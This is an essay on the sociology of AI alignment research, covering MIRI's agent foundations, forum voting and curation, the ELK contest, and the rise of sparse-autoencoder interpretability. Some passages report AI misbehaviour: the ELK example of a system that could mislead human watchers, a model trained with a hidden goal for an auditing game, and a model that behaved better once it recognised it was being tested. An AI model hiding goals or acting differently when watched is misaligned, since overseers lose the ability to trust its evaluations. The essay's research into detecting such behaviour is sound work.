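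Supporters tried to find a new organisation for the team. One had drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that this research might be critical and should be ready in case AI systems become able to help with it. After talking to the team, the supporter came to prefer a separate organisation, which could raise its own money and would not depend on people who had lost hope in the work. A new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), applied to SFF on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received only relatively small amounts, and researchers seemed likely to have to keep applying for funding separately.

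When the leaders withdrew, the researchers lost their salaries, and at least one kept working on the same topic. This is fairly good evidence that the team did not work on agent foundations mainly out of loyalty. It is weaker evidence about everyone else. People who had spent years on the mathematics could judge it for themselves, and they also had the most to lose by giving it up. A newcomer in 2024 had neither the experience to judge it nor as much to lose. According to a researcher whom MIRI once supported, many people took MIRI's admission of defeat to mean that any approach of this kind was doomed.

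An exchange on LessWrong shows how that can happen. One participant argued that MIRI's leaders had decided the work was not worth funding even though MIRI had plenty of money saved, and that their experience should count for something. Another replied that this judgment applied only to the research MIRI had been funding. The second participant was still optimistic about several other theoretical approaches, nearly all of which Yudkowsky and Soares had apparently not been considering, and recommended arguing for a position directly instead of citing a trusted organisation.

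Ngo, who used to work for AI companies, writes in *What just happened?* that he is now excited about agent foundations as a way of aligning AI systems built from neural networks. As he understands it, MIRI had instead hoped to use agent foundations to build an AI of its own.

Christiano was active on LessWrong from 2010 and wrote several agent foundations papers before he came to think that people might build human-level AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. He called this prosaic AI and argued that researchers could start working on how to align it. Many people accepted his view but often worked on something other than what he had planned. At OpenAI, they developed RLHF much further than the amplification schemes he had meant it to support. The evaluation group METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which he founded.

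### Founder effects

A researcher whom MIRI once supported thinks something like biology's founder effect happened there. In a founder effect, a few individuals start a new population, and their descendants share unusual traits simply because the founders had them. The researcher considers the broad goals of agent foundations essential to any serious approach to alignment and says that MIRI made solid contributions. But the researcher also describes an echo chamber, poor organisation and too little attention to earlier research, which the researcher attributes to hubris. The complaint is plausible because so many of MIRI's readers and staff had learned about the alignment problem from the same few people.

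Agent foundations is tiny beside interpretability in McAleese's count, but it would be one of the largest agendas in the field if newcomers had simply inherited Yudkowsky's choices. Another researcher thinks most alignment work ignores fatal objections, some of which Yudkowsky set out, and complains of having explained them to tens or hundreds of newcomers, who apparently carried on regardless. Yudkowsky seems to have had far more lasting influence on which danger people worry about than on the methods they use against it.

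### When star scientists die

It is hard to tell how much a leader shapes a field while he is still leading it. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at a median age of 61, while still active in research. A scientist may choose to leave a field because it is going badly, but death usually has nothing to do with how the research is going. Studying deaths therefore makes it easier to separate the leader's influence from the field's prospects.

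For each star who had died, Azoulay and colleagues took the papers the star had published as senior author in the last five years of life. An algorithm found related papers by comparing titles, abstracts and subject keywords. Each set of related papers counted as a subfield, for a total of 3,076. They built another 31,142 subfields the same way from papers by stars who were still alive, matched by journal, year, number of authors, citations and the star's age. They left out the stars' own papers, so a dead star's lost output could not by itself produce a decline. Then they compared how the number of papers changed in the two groups.

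| Papers counted | Change after the star's death, relative to matched subfields |
|---|---|
| All authors | +5.2% (imprecise) |
| The star's former collaborators | −20.7% |
| Everyone else | +8.6% |
| Everyone else, least-cited quarter of papers | −3% (imprecise) |
| Everyone else, most-cited 1% of papers | +38% |

Activity was falling in both groups by then, as it often does when a topic ages, so an increase of 8.6 per cent could mean that other scientists' papers fell from 10 a year to 8.7 where the star had died and to 8 elsewhere. The effects grew over time, and after five years the extra papers by other scientists fully made up for those the collaborators no longer wrote.

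Much of the new work came from people in other fields. They wrote about mainstream topics in the subfield, but most of the growth was in papers that did not build on the star's work. The large increase among the most-cited papers suggests that the subfields had been missing something valuable, although scientists can also cite a paper heavily because its topic is fashionable.

The prospect of challenging a leading figure seems to have been enough to discourage outsiders, and most of the new entry was in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star. Azoulay and colleagues do not think the stars kept outsiders away by controlling money or journals. Fewer than one in a hundred of the stars sat on a committee that reviewed grant applications for the National Institutes of Health. Fewer outsiders came in where the star's collaborators could limit access to funding or publication, and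 there are signs that the same was true where the collaborators were especially tight-knit. In the working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long".

They warn against applying their findings to sciences organised differently, such as pure mathematics, where teams are very small. Agent foundations is closer to pure mathematics than to medicine in this respect. MIRI's withdrawal also differed from a death. It left room for outsiders, but Yudkowsky and Soares announced at the same time that the work was unlikely to pay off in time. After a star scientist's death, the number of federal grants behind other scientists' papers in the subfield rose by about 12 per cent, whereas MIRI took its funding with it.

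The findings still suggest where to look for ideas that a field dominated by a few people may be missing. A count of alignment researchers would leave out, for example, a mathematician who looked at the subject in 2015, saw how closely it was associated with Yudkowsky and went back to number theory. What former MIRI staff do next is also an incomplete measure of agent foundations, because the stars' collaborators published less and other people made up the difference over about five years. If agent foundations followed the same timetable, it would not fully recover until 2029.

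## Online forums: LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Someone who disagrees with Yudkowsky about alignment can open an account on LessWrong, the site he founded in 2009, and argue against him there. Mentors, funders and employers can support only a limited number of people, but a forum has room for any number of posts. Readers' time is limited, though, and votes and moderators' decisions largely determine which posts they read. The Alignment Forum, which the LessWrong team launched in 2018 for researchers in the field, also has a strict admissions process.

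### Votes, curation and the yearly review

LessWrong users vote posts and comments up or down. A user's karma is the total of the points on everything she writes, and users with more karma have stronger votes. Users can also hold down the vote button to cast a "strong" vote. A help page by jimrandomh and other users lists the vote weights.

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
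| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 500,000 | 2 | 16 |

A strong vote from someone with 10,000 karma is therefore worth as much as ordinary votes from nine new users. The front page ranks new posts by karma and age, so a heavy early upvote also keeps a post visible to more people who might upvote it. Karma isn't specific to a subject, so a user who earned hers with essays on decision theory votes with the same strength on an interpretability result.

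The Effective Altruism Forum also gives stronger votes to users with more karma, and its users disagree about how far this should go. One complained in *Vote power should scale with karma* that a couple of heavy downvotes deep in a thread can sink a reasonable comment. Another thought that weighted votes help keep moderation manageable, and usually agreed with the voters when a post had fallen below zero. This is a good defence of weighted voting against spam or rudeness, but a weaker one for research, because experienced users can all share the same mistake.

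LessWrong's moderators choose about three posts a week to "curate". In January 2025 they were emailing these to more than 30,000 subscribers, and usually over half opened the message. That readership is more than ten times the size of the whole AI safety field, which McAleese put at about 1,100 people, so most recipients don't work in the field, though some may later join it. Curated posts come almost entirely from the front page, which moderators reserve for lasting explanations and generally keep free of discussions about the community itself. A newcomer is therefore more likely to come across an explanation of an agenda than an argument about who funds it.

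The site has two ways of correcting hasty votes. Since 2022, readers have been able to vote separately on whether they agree with a comment and whether it is worth reading. In an annual review, users nominate, discuss and vote again on posts from the previous year, after they have had time to see whether the ideas held up. By the time of the review, a researcher who chose a topic because of an exciting post may have been working on it for a year.

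### Getting into the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum's guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, dates from 2021 and is still on the site. It gives the number of members as 50 to 100. Only members can post without review, and each of them can also promote other people's posts from LessWrong. Administrators are likely to offer membership only after several existing members are excited about someone's work, even if that person works on alignment for a living. They recommend posting good research on LessWrong to get noticed. Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work directly. Administrators promise a decision within three days, with at least a sentence of explanation if they reject the post, which appears on LessWrong in the meantime.

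In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, a doctoral student working on interpretability recalled applying twice in 2020 and never hearing back. A co-author who was already a member asked a moderator they knew, who suggested that the student post to LessWrong first, but the two decided to just use the co-author's account. An administrator explained in the same discussion that a member is more like a curator than an author, and that the site almost never invites anyone without a long record of good contributions. The curator role justifies a high bar, but applicants should still get an answer.

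One administrator wrote in *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum* that nobody had been paying active attention to promoting posts or adding users. So if a post never reaches the Alignment Forum, a reader can't tell whether members thought it was weak or hadn't seen it. The administrator planned to read through candidates' comments and ask, "would I reliably promote content like this?"

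Selection by existing members could favour the agendas they already like. The only figures on early members' preferences come from a survey of 34 people who used the site during its trial period. They rated, out of five, how much they wanted to see each kind of post. Theoretical work typical of MIRI or Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI scored 4.4, and machine learning work typical of the safety teams at OpenAI or DeepMind scored 4.2. With so few respondents, the difference is too small to show a preference.

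There is more direct evidence that the site's reading advice influenced at least one newcomer. Under *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the guide recommends four series of posts, on embedded agency (a part of agent foundations), Christiano's iterated amplification, value learning, and Ngo's general case for concern about advanced AI. One reader who found the list in late 2021 started with embedded agency because it was at the top. The reader thought it was a confusing introduction and didn't know at first that anything beyond the four was important to read. Others later pointed out that the list had nothing on interpretability, and the site's staff agreed that it needed updating, but the same four series are still there.

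### How eliciting latent knowledge spread

Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) published its report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) in December 2021. In the main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show after each possible action. If a thief hung a picture of the diamond in front of a camera, the system might infer that the diamond was gone, while a person watching the footage would see nothing wrong.

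The developers want the system to answer truthfully when they ask whether the diamond is still there. They can train it on questions to which people know the answer, but two strategies produce correct answers to those: answering from the system's own information, and predicting what a person watching the footage would believe. The strategies give different answers only when the footage misleads people, and people can't grade the answers then. ARC wanted a training method that would produce the first strategy and not the second.

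Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) suited a forum well because readers could work on it without a laboratory, a supervisor or access to a model. They could propose a training method, and someone else could reply with a case in which it would fail. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center ran a contest that drew 197 proposals and awarded $274,000. Separate prizes of $50,000 and $100,000 for a solution went unclaimed. Later that year, a post about promising new alignment researchers was written for readers who already knew about ELK.

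The same post noted that people who read a lot about alignment start thinking in everyone else's terms, such as "latent knowledge". It praised Shoshannah Tekofsky for writing down her own ideas for solving alignment before she read other people's. Her ideas were unlikely to work, but she could return to them if reading the established agendas made her less creative. Most newcomers don't do this, so they can't easily tell later which of their opinions came from the forum.

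The number of contest proposals shows that ELK attracted a lot of effort, but not how many entrants were still working on it a year later. MATS began in the same winter as the ELK report, which makes their influences hard to separate. If someone entered the contest, joined a fellowship and then published on ELK, the post may have given her the idea, but the fellowship gave her a mentor and time to pursue it. Researchers could separate these influences better by matching the entrants' names to later papers and fellowship streams, and then asking people when they first decided to work on the problem.

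A contest can also make a problem famous without keeping researchers working on it. If many entrants gave up and moved to other work, as Alice does in Wentworth's example, ELK could have been one of the best-known problems in the field even though few people worked on it full-time.

### What prizes pay for

An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, left a better record of its participants' motives. It ran for four rounds, mostly in 2018, and the last round had about 30 fewer entries than the first. One entrant felt discouraged in the second round because the winning entries looked more polished than anything the entrant could realistically produce. The entrant would probably have stopped if the prize had been the only motivation. A non-entrant observed that all the winners seemed to work on alignment full-time or have financial support that let them concentrate on it. One winner partly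 disagreed, having used spare time from coursework and research on molecule design to develop an idea for limiting AI systems' side effects.

The prize helped set out at least one research agenda. A researcher who usually published only proofs said that an essay on the learning-theoretic agenda, which uses the mathematics of learning to study alignment, would probably not have existed without the prize, or would have come out much later. The researcher then offered about four hours a week to mentor newcomers who wanted to work on the agenda, but didn't know how to reach them. Building a group of researchers around it would have taken something like a fellowship.

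One organiser concluded from the discussion that beginners needed gradual rewards and mentoring more than a competition. Someone else argued that a few rounds were too short a test, because people won't spend six months on an idea unless they trust that the prizes will continue. ELK drew a much larger response, which fits the view that bigger prizes help, but ARC also gave entrants a well-defined problem and was already well known.

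Prizes can also influence which agendas get funding. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* describes a competition that closed in May 2023 and paid $225,000 to six entries. Open Philanthropy wanted new considerations that might change its views on when advanced AI would arrive and how dangerous it would be. A successful entry could change the funder's views and so affect grantees who had never read it.

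### A false upvote and a hit song

ELK might have become popular because it was an unusually good problem, or partly because early readers liked it and others followed. One case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but two experiments show how much difference early popularity can make.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor's *Social Influence Bias* (2013) reports an experiment on a news site whose users vote on one another's comments. The experiment covered 101,281 comments over five months, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers randomly gave some new comments a false upvote and others a false downvote, and left the rest alone. A false upvote made a further positive rating 32 per cent more likely and raised final scores by 25 per cent on average. False downvotes made no overall difference to final scores because enough readers corrected them.

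The researchers also investigated why this happened. Taylor (2013) reported in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary for general readers, that the false votes drew more people into voting, with little sign that they attracted a different kind of voter. Groups of users also became more likely to choose an upvote over a downvote, which suggests that the early vote changed some people's opinion of the comment.

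*Meta*, a LessWrong post on social influence and karma, suggested that the same bias could affect the site's own votes. An early vote could matter more there, since one experienced user can add nine points or more. But the herding in the experiment varied by topic, and readers may judge a technical argument more carefully than a comment on the news. Someone who had interviewed LessWrong users also guessed that 30 to 60 per cent of them have a "correct" score in mind and vote to move a post towards it. These users would counteract herding by withholding upvotes from a post that already had more points than they thought it deserved.

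In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts invited 14,341 people to a website where they could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. Some visitors saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split among eight "worlds" that started out identical and developed separately, and they also saw how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song.

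In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose independently, and a song's success varied more between worlds than between groups of independent choosers. Both effects grew in a second experiment, in which the site listed songs by popularity, much as a forum's front page favours posts with high scores. The songs that independent choosers liked best still rarely did badly, and those they liked least rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

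By analogy, upvotes alone probably won't make an agenda dominant if most researchers would reject it on their own, but chance could decide which of several reasonable agendas gets the most attention. The analogy is seriously limited because Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who chose independently. That standard is sensible for pop songs, but an alignment agenda can be unpopular with every independent reader and still be the one that would work. Agendas also change as people join them, since researchers can fix a weak method, whereas downloading a song doesn't improve it.

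### Mapping the community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues looked at forums as part of a wider culture in a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then examined four sites where the community develops and spreads them: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

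They found that several overlapping groups had merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student who joins a reading group, follows online debates about AI and the future of humanity, and decides to work on reducing the risks. Still influenced by this community, the student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading research posted to the same forums.

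This is a convincing account of how someone comes to share the community's worries. It explains much less about why she might choose debate over interpretability, since people on both agendas read the same forums and enter the same contests. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in depth, so their study can't show that AI safety is more closed or relies more on its own institutions than other young fields. Their article appeared in a special issue critical of the AI industry's power, which Tech Policy Press discusses in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. A talk notice from Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) mentions a related project on alignment researchers' working practices, which would be more relevant to the choice between agendas.

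Kirchner and colleagues tried to divide up the field in 2022, using forum posts and papers. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) summarises the five clusters they found: alignment of agents that act in an environment, theoretical foundations, alignment of tools such as classifiers and language models, AI governance, and the study of human values. It lists interpretability and scalable oversight as examples of work on tools. Arb's 2025 review splits these into many separate agendas. The clusters are a useful record of the literature at the time, but they can't show influence, because two people may write about the same subject without having read each other.

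*A genealogy of AI safety*, a more recent mapping posted on LessWrong, reports that interpretability gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, while in governance, funding outpaced publications. If the pattern is right, people took up interpretability for reasons other than grants. But $1 million is implausibly low for the field's total spending on interpretability. Two average grants from the UK's Alignment Project would exceed it, and lists of grants leave out the salaries that Anthropic and Google DeepMind pay their interpretability researchers.

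### Forums and academic review

In 2023, David Krueger asked on LessWrong why so many safety researchers outside universities don't publish in the usual machine learning venues. According to Transformer, he reported three common answers: they already work with everyone they want to talk to, they don't know how to write machine learning papers, and they are busy with other things and nobody wants to write the papers. He also warned that some claims popular on LessWrong make established academics think its users are ignorant and very sure of themselves.

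The first answer is the most worrying, because people who work together are likely to have read the same arguments and may overlook the same problems. An academic reviewer might know of an older method that does the same job, or might reject an assumption that everyone on the forum shares. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that almost every academic discipline has adopted peer review, and that governments rely on it when they can't judge technical work themselves. Peer review also matters to newcomers for a practical reason. University hiring committees can assess a conference paper more easily than a LessWrong post, so a researcher who has only posts may find it harder to move to an agenda based mainly in universities.

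Forum users can reply that academic review is often slow and poor. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. Reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and enough of them have used ChatGPT to do their reviews that ICML, a major machine learning conference, publicly condemned the practice. Most machine learning researchers post papers online before review, and Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, said people have usually seen the big papers on Twitter before the conference.

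Forums can also bring in critics whom a journal would struggle to recruit, such as Marks, who wrote a detailed reply to Ngo's post about safety research at AI companies. Forum readers reward attacks on popular agendas too. Wentworth found a large audience for his complaint that most of the field avoids the hard problems, and critics of interpretability have been well received. Newcomers who read these posts find objections that they would rarely see in papers promoting those agendas.

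But Ngo and Wentworth were both well known before they wrote those posts. A graduate student with the same criticism would have had to win readers without a reputation, and an academic who rejects the forum's basic assumptions might not post at all. Editors could test how much this matters by removing the names from a set of forum posts and asking academic reviewers and experienced forum users to list the errors in each. If the two groups found mostly different errors, researchers would have a good reason to use both kinds of review. They can already post a draft on LessWrong, correct it and submit it to a conference. The main drawback is the time it takes to write the paper, which Jacob Hilton, now head of ARC, says can seem wasted to someone who expects human-level AI within two years.

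## Research fashion: the rise and retreat of mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability received little academic review in its first few years. Until mid-2023, its researchers mostly shared results on blogs and forums, in Discord and Slack groups and at invitation-only workshops, according to *Mechanistic?*, a history of the field (Saphra and Wiegreffe 2024). Some alignment researchers argued against publishing, fearing the findings would speed up AI. The agenda still grew from a handful of people around 2020 to perhaps a few hundred in 2025. That year, one of its best-known teams cut back its work on the field's most popular method, and it later gave up the original goal. Part of this rise and retreat may have been fashion, with people taking up or dropping the topic partly because others had.

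### From image neurons to a movement

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the Circuits series, which he and other OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. They studied networks that recognise images and tried to work out what each neuron does from its connections to other neurons. They found, for example, neurons that responded to curves. Olah wanted a name that would separate this work from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer and were losing credibility at the time. AI Frontiers describes a 2020 test in which the maps barely changed when researchers filled whole layers of the network with random values, so the maps can't have shown much of what the network had learned.

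Several of these researchers moved to Anthropic and in 2021 switched to studying language models. They compared their aim to turning a compiled program back into source code that people can read. One of their best-known early findings was the induction head, a component of language models that continues repeated patterns. Given the text "ABABA", it finds an earlier "A" and predicts the "B" that followed it.

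Many newcomers came from outside language research, or from outside machine learning altogether. They often joined because they thought language models might threaten humanity and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. Specialists in natural language processing had been doing similar work since at least 2016 and running a popular workshop on it since 2018, and some complained that the newcomers kept reinventing old methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe conclude that "mechanistic" often describes a community more than a method. This partly follows from their decision to assign papers to communities by the lead authors' background and contacts. But Nanda's 2022 guide also used culture and "research taste" to explain what made the field distinct.

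Nanda did a lot to make the field easier to join. When Filan interviewed him in early 2023, shortly before he joined DeepMind, he was working independently and producing resources to help build the field. Newcomers can now also use coding tutorials by Callum McDougall. In July 2025 Nanda told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that beginners need only a free online notebook and a fairly small number of concepts. He advises them to replicate a paper and then extend it. Ines's classmates on the introductory course could do this without a supervisor or a grant, whereas a debate experiment would have required them to recruit human judges.

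### How a sparse autoencoder works

Early researchers hoped that each neuron in a network would have one meaning, but many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that a model represents a concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of many neurons, and that these directions overlap, so the model can represent more concepts than it has neurons. Sparse autoencoders are used to find these directions.

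Researchers first run the model on a huge amount of text and record its activations, the list of numbers x that one layer produces for each word or part of a word. In a common version, the autoencoder then converts x into a much longer list f and uses f to rebuild an approximation of x:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry in f is a latent, and each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the directions whose latents are active. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to make this total as small as possible:

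‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first part is the reconstruction error. The second part penalises active latents, and a larger λ leaves fewer of them active on any one word. Researchers then read the passages on which a latent is most active and guess what it stands for, so they don't have to choose in advance which concepts to look for. Autoencoders with around 100,000 latents are common, and the largest Nanda has seen had 12 or 16 million. Anthropic used one to find a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers turned it up, the company's model Claude mentioned the bridge in almost every answer, including a recipe for spaghetti and meatballs.

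The method depends on sparsity being a good substitute for interpretability, and sometimes it isn't. Suppose one latent stands for words that begin with E and another for the word "elephant". Both should be active on "elephant", and if each has strength 1, the sparsity penalty is 2λ. Training can reduce the penalty to λ by letting the elephant latent carry the information about the first letter too. The other latent then stands for "begins with E, except elephant", so anyone who uses it to find words beginning with E will miss "elephant". Researchers call this feature absorption and have since reduced it with a modified design, but Nanda says other problems remain.

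### The surge of 2023 and 2024

Neuroscientists used sparse autoencoders long before interpretability researchers did. Nanda points to a 2021 paper, with Yann LeCun as senior author, that anticipated the later work, but Facebook's AI researchers didn't continue with it. Interest surged after two papers came out at almost the same time in 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and others wrote one at MATS under Lee Sharkey, and Trenton Bricken led the other at Anthropic. The Anthropic team studied a tiny one-layer model and still found surprises, including three latents for Base64, a way of encoding data as letters and numbers. Nanda says that sparse autoencoders then became "a bit of a craze" for most of 2024.

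Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 follow-ups to the Anthropic paper, all from 2024, and seven earlier works on sparse coding by language researchers, dated 2018 to 2023. They chose these as examples, so the counts are incomplete, but the difference in pace is large. It is consistent with researchers taking up the method because of who was using it, but also with the 2023 papers being more convincing than earlier ones.

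Anthropic influenced how the Google DeepMind team worked. In its first progress update, the team named two main goals, scaling sparse autoencoders to larger models and studying them further, and credited Anthropic's monthly updates as the inspiration for the format. The team later released a free set of autoencoders for Google's open model Gemma 2. Training them took about 20 petabytes of storage and roughly as much computing power as training GPT-3. The release let anyone start a project on this expensive method at almost no cost, which probably drew even more newcomers.

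### The test against simpler probes

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the DeepMind team reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than a linear probe, a much older method that needs less compute, at detecting harmful requests in users' prompts. They wanted a method that worked even when the prompt included a jailbreak, which is wording designed to get a model to comply. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and labels the prompt harmful if the total is above a threshold. Researchers set the weights using prompts they have already labelled.

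The team used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, with 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 examples that differed from the training data. This last set came from other collections of prompts. It included jailbreaks absent from the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as asking the model to repeat an alarming text in capital letters. The team expected a probe built from a few latents to do well on this set because it would be less able to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

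The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe using a single latent couldn't fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 latents fit the training data and handled similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction. It did significantly worse on the unfamiliar prompts than a probe trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

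The interviewer for 80,000 Hours quoted a detection rate of 99.9 per cent for the linear probes. Nanda called this technically true but said it would impress people more than it should, because nobody had yet had much chance to attack such probes in real use. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to the autoencoders, which had helped the team notice that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team then removed these differences so the linear probe couldn't rely on them.

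Smith and colleagues found the result disheartening but wouldn't have changed direction because of it alone. They also cited disappointing results from projects on other kinds of probing, making models forget information and steering their behaviour. In the probing project, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that simple methods could match the apparent advantages of sparse autoencoders, including in spotting poor data. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how promising results kept disappearing when the researchers looked hard for a strong rival method, although they "really wanted SAEs to win". Nanda and Rajamanoharan, of the DeepMind team, co-authored the probing paper, so it is not fully independent support for that team's conclusion.

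Sparse autoencoders have done better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In an auditing game at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged several teams to find it. A team with a sparse autoencoder won. But one of the researchers behind the game later said that a simple search by meaning had also worked well. Such results left this researcher less impressed by the autoencoder's success and inclined to think that interpretability has an advantage on fewer tasks.

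### From reverse-engineering to practical problems

At the end of November 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced a larger change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. It had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on problems that matter for the safety of human-level AI, starting with the simplest methods. Nanda (2025) explained the change in a talk dated 1 December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team said that it had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity without knowing how small the error had to be for the method to be useful. It also said that in the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, it had learned little about whether the method could do what the team hoped.

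The team's main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to zero because the model had become better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the activations associated with this recognition and subtracted it, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. The subtraction could have had side effects, so the rate may not be 8 per cent when the model simply doesn't notice the test. Still, the researchers repaired a broken safety test by altering the model's activations, without coming close to fully explaining the model.

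By May 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team had deprioritised only basic research on sparse autoencoders. It still planned to use them as a tool and to study other interpretability problems, such as how models reason. That month, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepMind was deprioritising mechanistic interpretability. A student who read their article could have concluded that a leading team had abandoned the whole agenda. The team didn't announce its new approach until six months later, and even then it said ambitious reverse-engineering shouldn't stop.

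The new approach also has critics. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that researchers can rarely say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will help, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin restricted to plans that would produce results within ten years. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that tools that explain a model's activations in ordinary language could report that the model was thinking about being tested when nothing in the activations supports this. The DeepMind team would presumably check for such errors by testing predictions, but nobody can yet run those tests on the future models that matter most.

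### Reasons for the agenda and explanations for its popularity

Dario Amodei argued in his April 2025 essay that people need to understand how models work to control the risks, and that interpretability could also help explain what models have learned about biology and whether they might be sentient. Nanda once published a list of 20 ways interpretability could help. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a critique written in 2023 while the field was growing fast, rejected most of them. It argued, for example, that finding a feature that responds to guns doesn't show whether a model is dangerous or merely able to recognise a gun. It also argued that researchers usually discover surprising behaviour by testing the model from outside, and only afterwards use interpretability to explain it.

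Hendrycks doesn't think reasons like Amodei's explain the agenda's popularity. He and Hiscott argue that its track record should determine how much attention it gets, and that the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers have had too much influence. They also say the field attracts mathematically minded people who like neat explanations. The follow-ups to Anthropic's 2023 paper show that the company influenced which topics people chose within the field. But Hendrycks and Hiscott give no figures for grants and no examples of researchers who joined the field because of grants. Hendrycks also has an interest in the dispute, since he helped develop representation engineering, a rival approach that studies patterns across many neurons.

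To help explain why established language researchers adopted the label "mechanistic interpretability", Saphra and Wiegreffe joke that the field offers students who need advisers, funders who need people to fund, and free pizza, a reference to student societies that discuss AI risk over meals. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic interpretability, and Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, had observed that it was the topic that most excited people about to start a doctorate. A professor who wanted good students therefore had a reason to call her work mechanistic even if her methods stayed the same. Counts based on the label exaggerate how many researchers changed topic, because they include people who only relabelled their work.

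Nanda puts more weight on the appeal of the work itself. He calls it "an enormous nerd snipe", a puzzle that clever people can't resist. He also thinks interpretability researchers are better than most safety researchers at presenting their work, which he counts among his own hobbies. Striking examples spread easily on Twitter, where he assumes that 95 per cent of readers never get past the first post in a thread. They see a model that keeps bringing up a bridge and don't ask whether a simple instruction would have had a similar effect. These factors can explain some of the excess enthusiasm without any pressure from employers or funders.

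### Is it popular because companies can use it?

A LessWrong user argued in a post that interpretability gets so much support because it can help companies build more capable AI, and that NASA would likewise have had a much smaller budget if its work hadn't overlapped with national security. Several replies disputed this. One commenter knew of no interpretability result that had made a major difference to capabilities, and thought commercial incentives explained only a small part of the field's popularity. The commenter thought researchers like interpretability because they can define a project clearly, make progress and find out quickly whether they were right. This person often argues that more people should work on problems without these advantages, but doesn't think a commercial motive is needed to explain why they don't.

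RLHF has been far more useful to companies than interpretability, and the same participant thought it was also far more attractive to their leaders. This suggests that usefulness was not the main reason so many newcomers chose interpretability. Another participant, who had spoken to a fair number of these newcomers, reported that they found interpretability projects cleaner and easier to explain to academics. The post's writer conceded that this might be the main cause.

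Oliver Habryka offered a version of the commercial explanation that could hold even if interpretability improved no products. A student who learns to run experiments on a model's internals gains skills useful in well-paid engineering jobs. Companies also know how to judge such work, so they may be more willing to let staff mentor people who do it. A critic found it plausible that students think about their own job prospects, but doubted that DeepMind supports interpretability mentors in order to recruit engineers for other teams. Surveys of applicants could test the claim about students, and records of where interpretability trainees later work could test the claim about DeepMind.

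In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who works on interpretability, gives examples of such research helping to improve capabilities. One is the discovery of induction heads, which he credits with helping researchers design better alternatives to the usual language model architecture. But once someone publishes such a discovery, any company can use it, so each company has less incentive to pay for the research.

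### Why Nanda thought the field was oversubscribed

When Nanda entered the field, he hoped researchers might understand everything important in a neural network. He had studied a small model trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock, and found that it used an unexpectedly elegant method based on waves. Larger models proved much messier. By July 2025 he no longer thought interpretability could guarantee that a model wasn't deceiving people, though he didn't think any other method could either.

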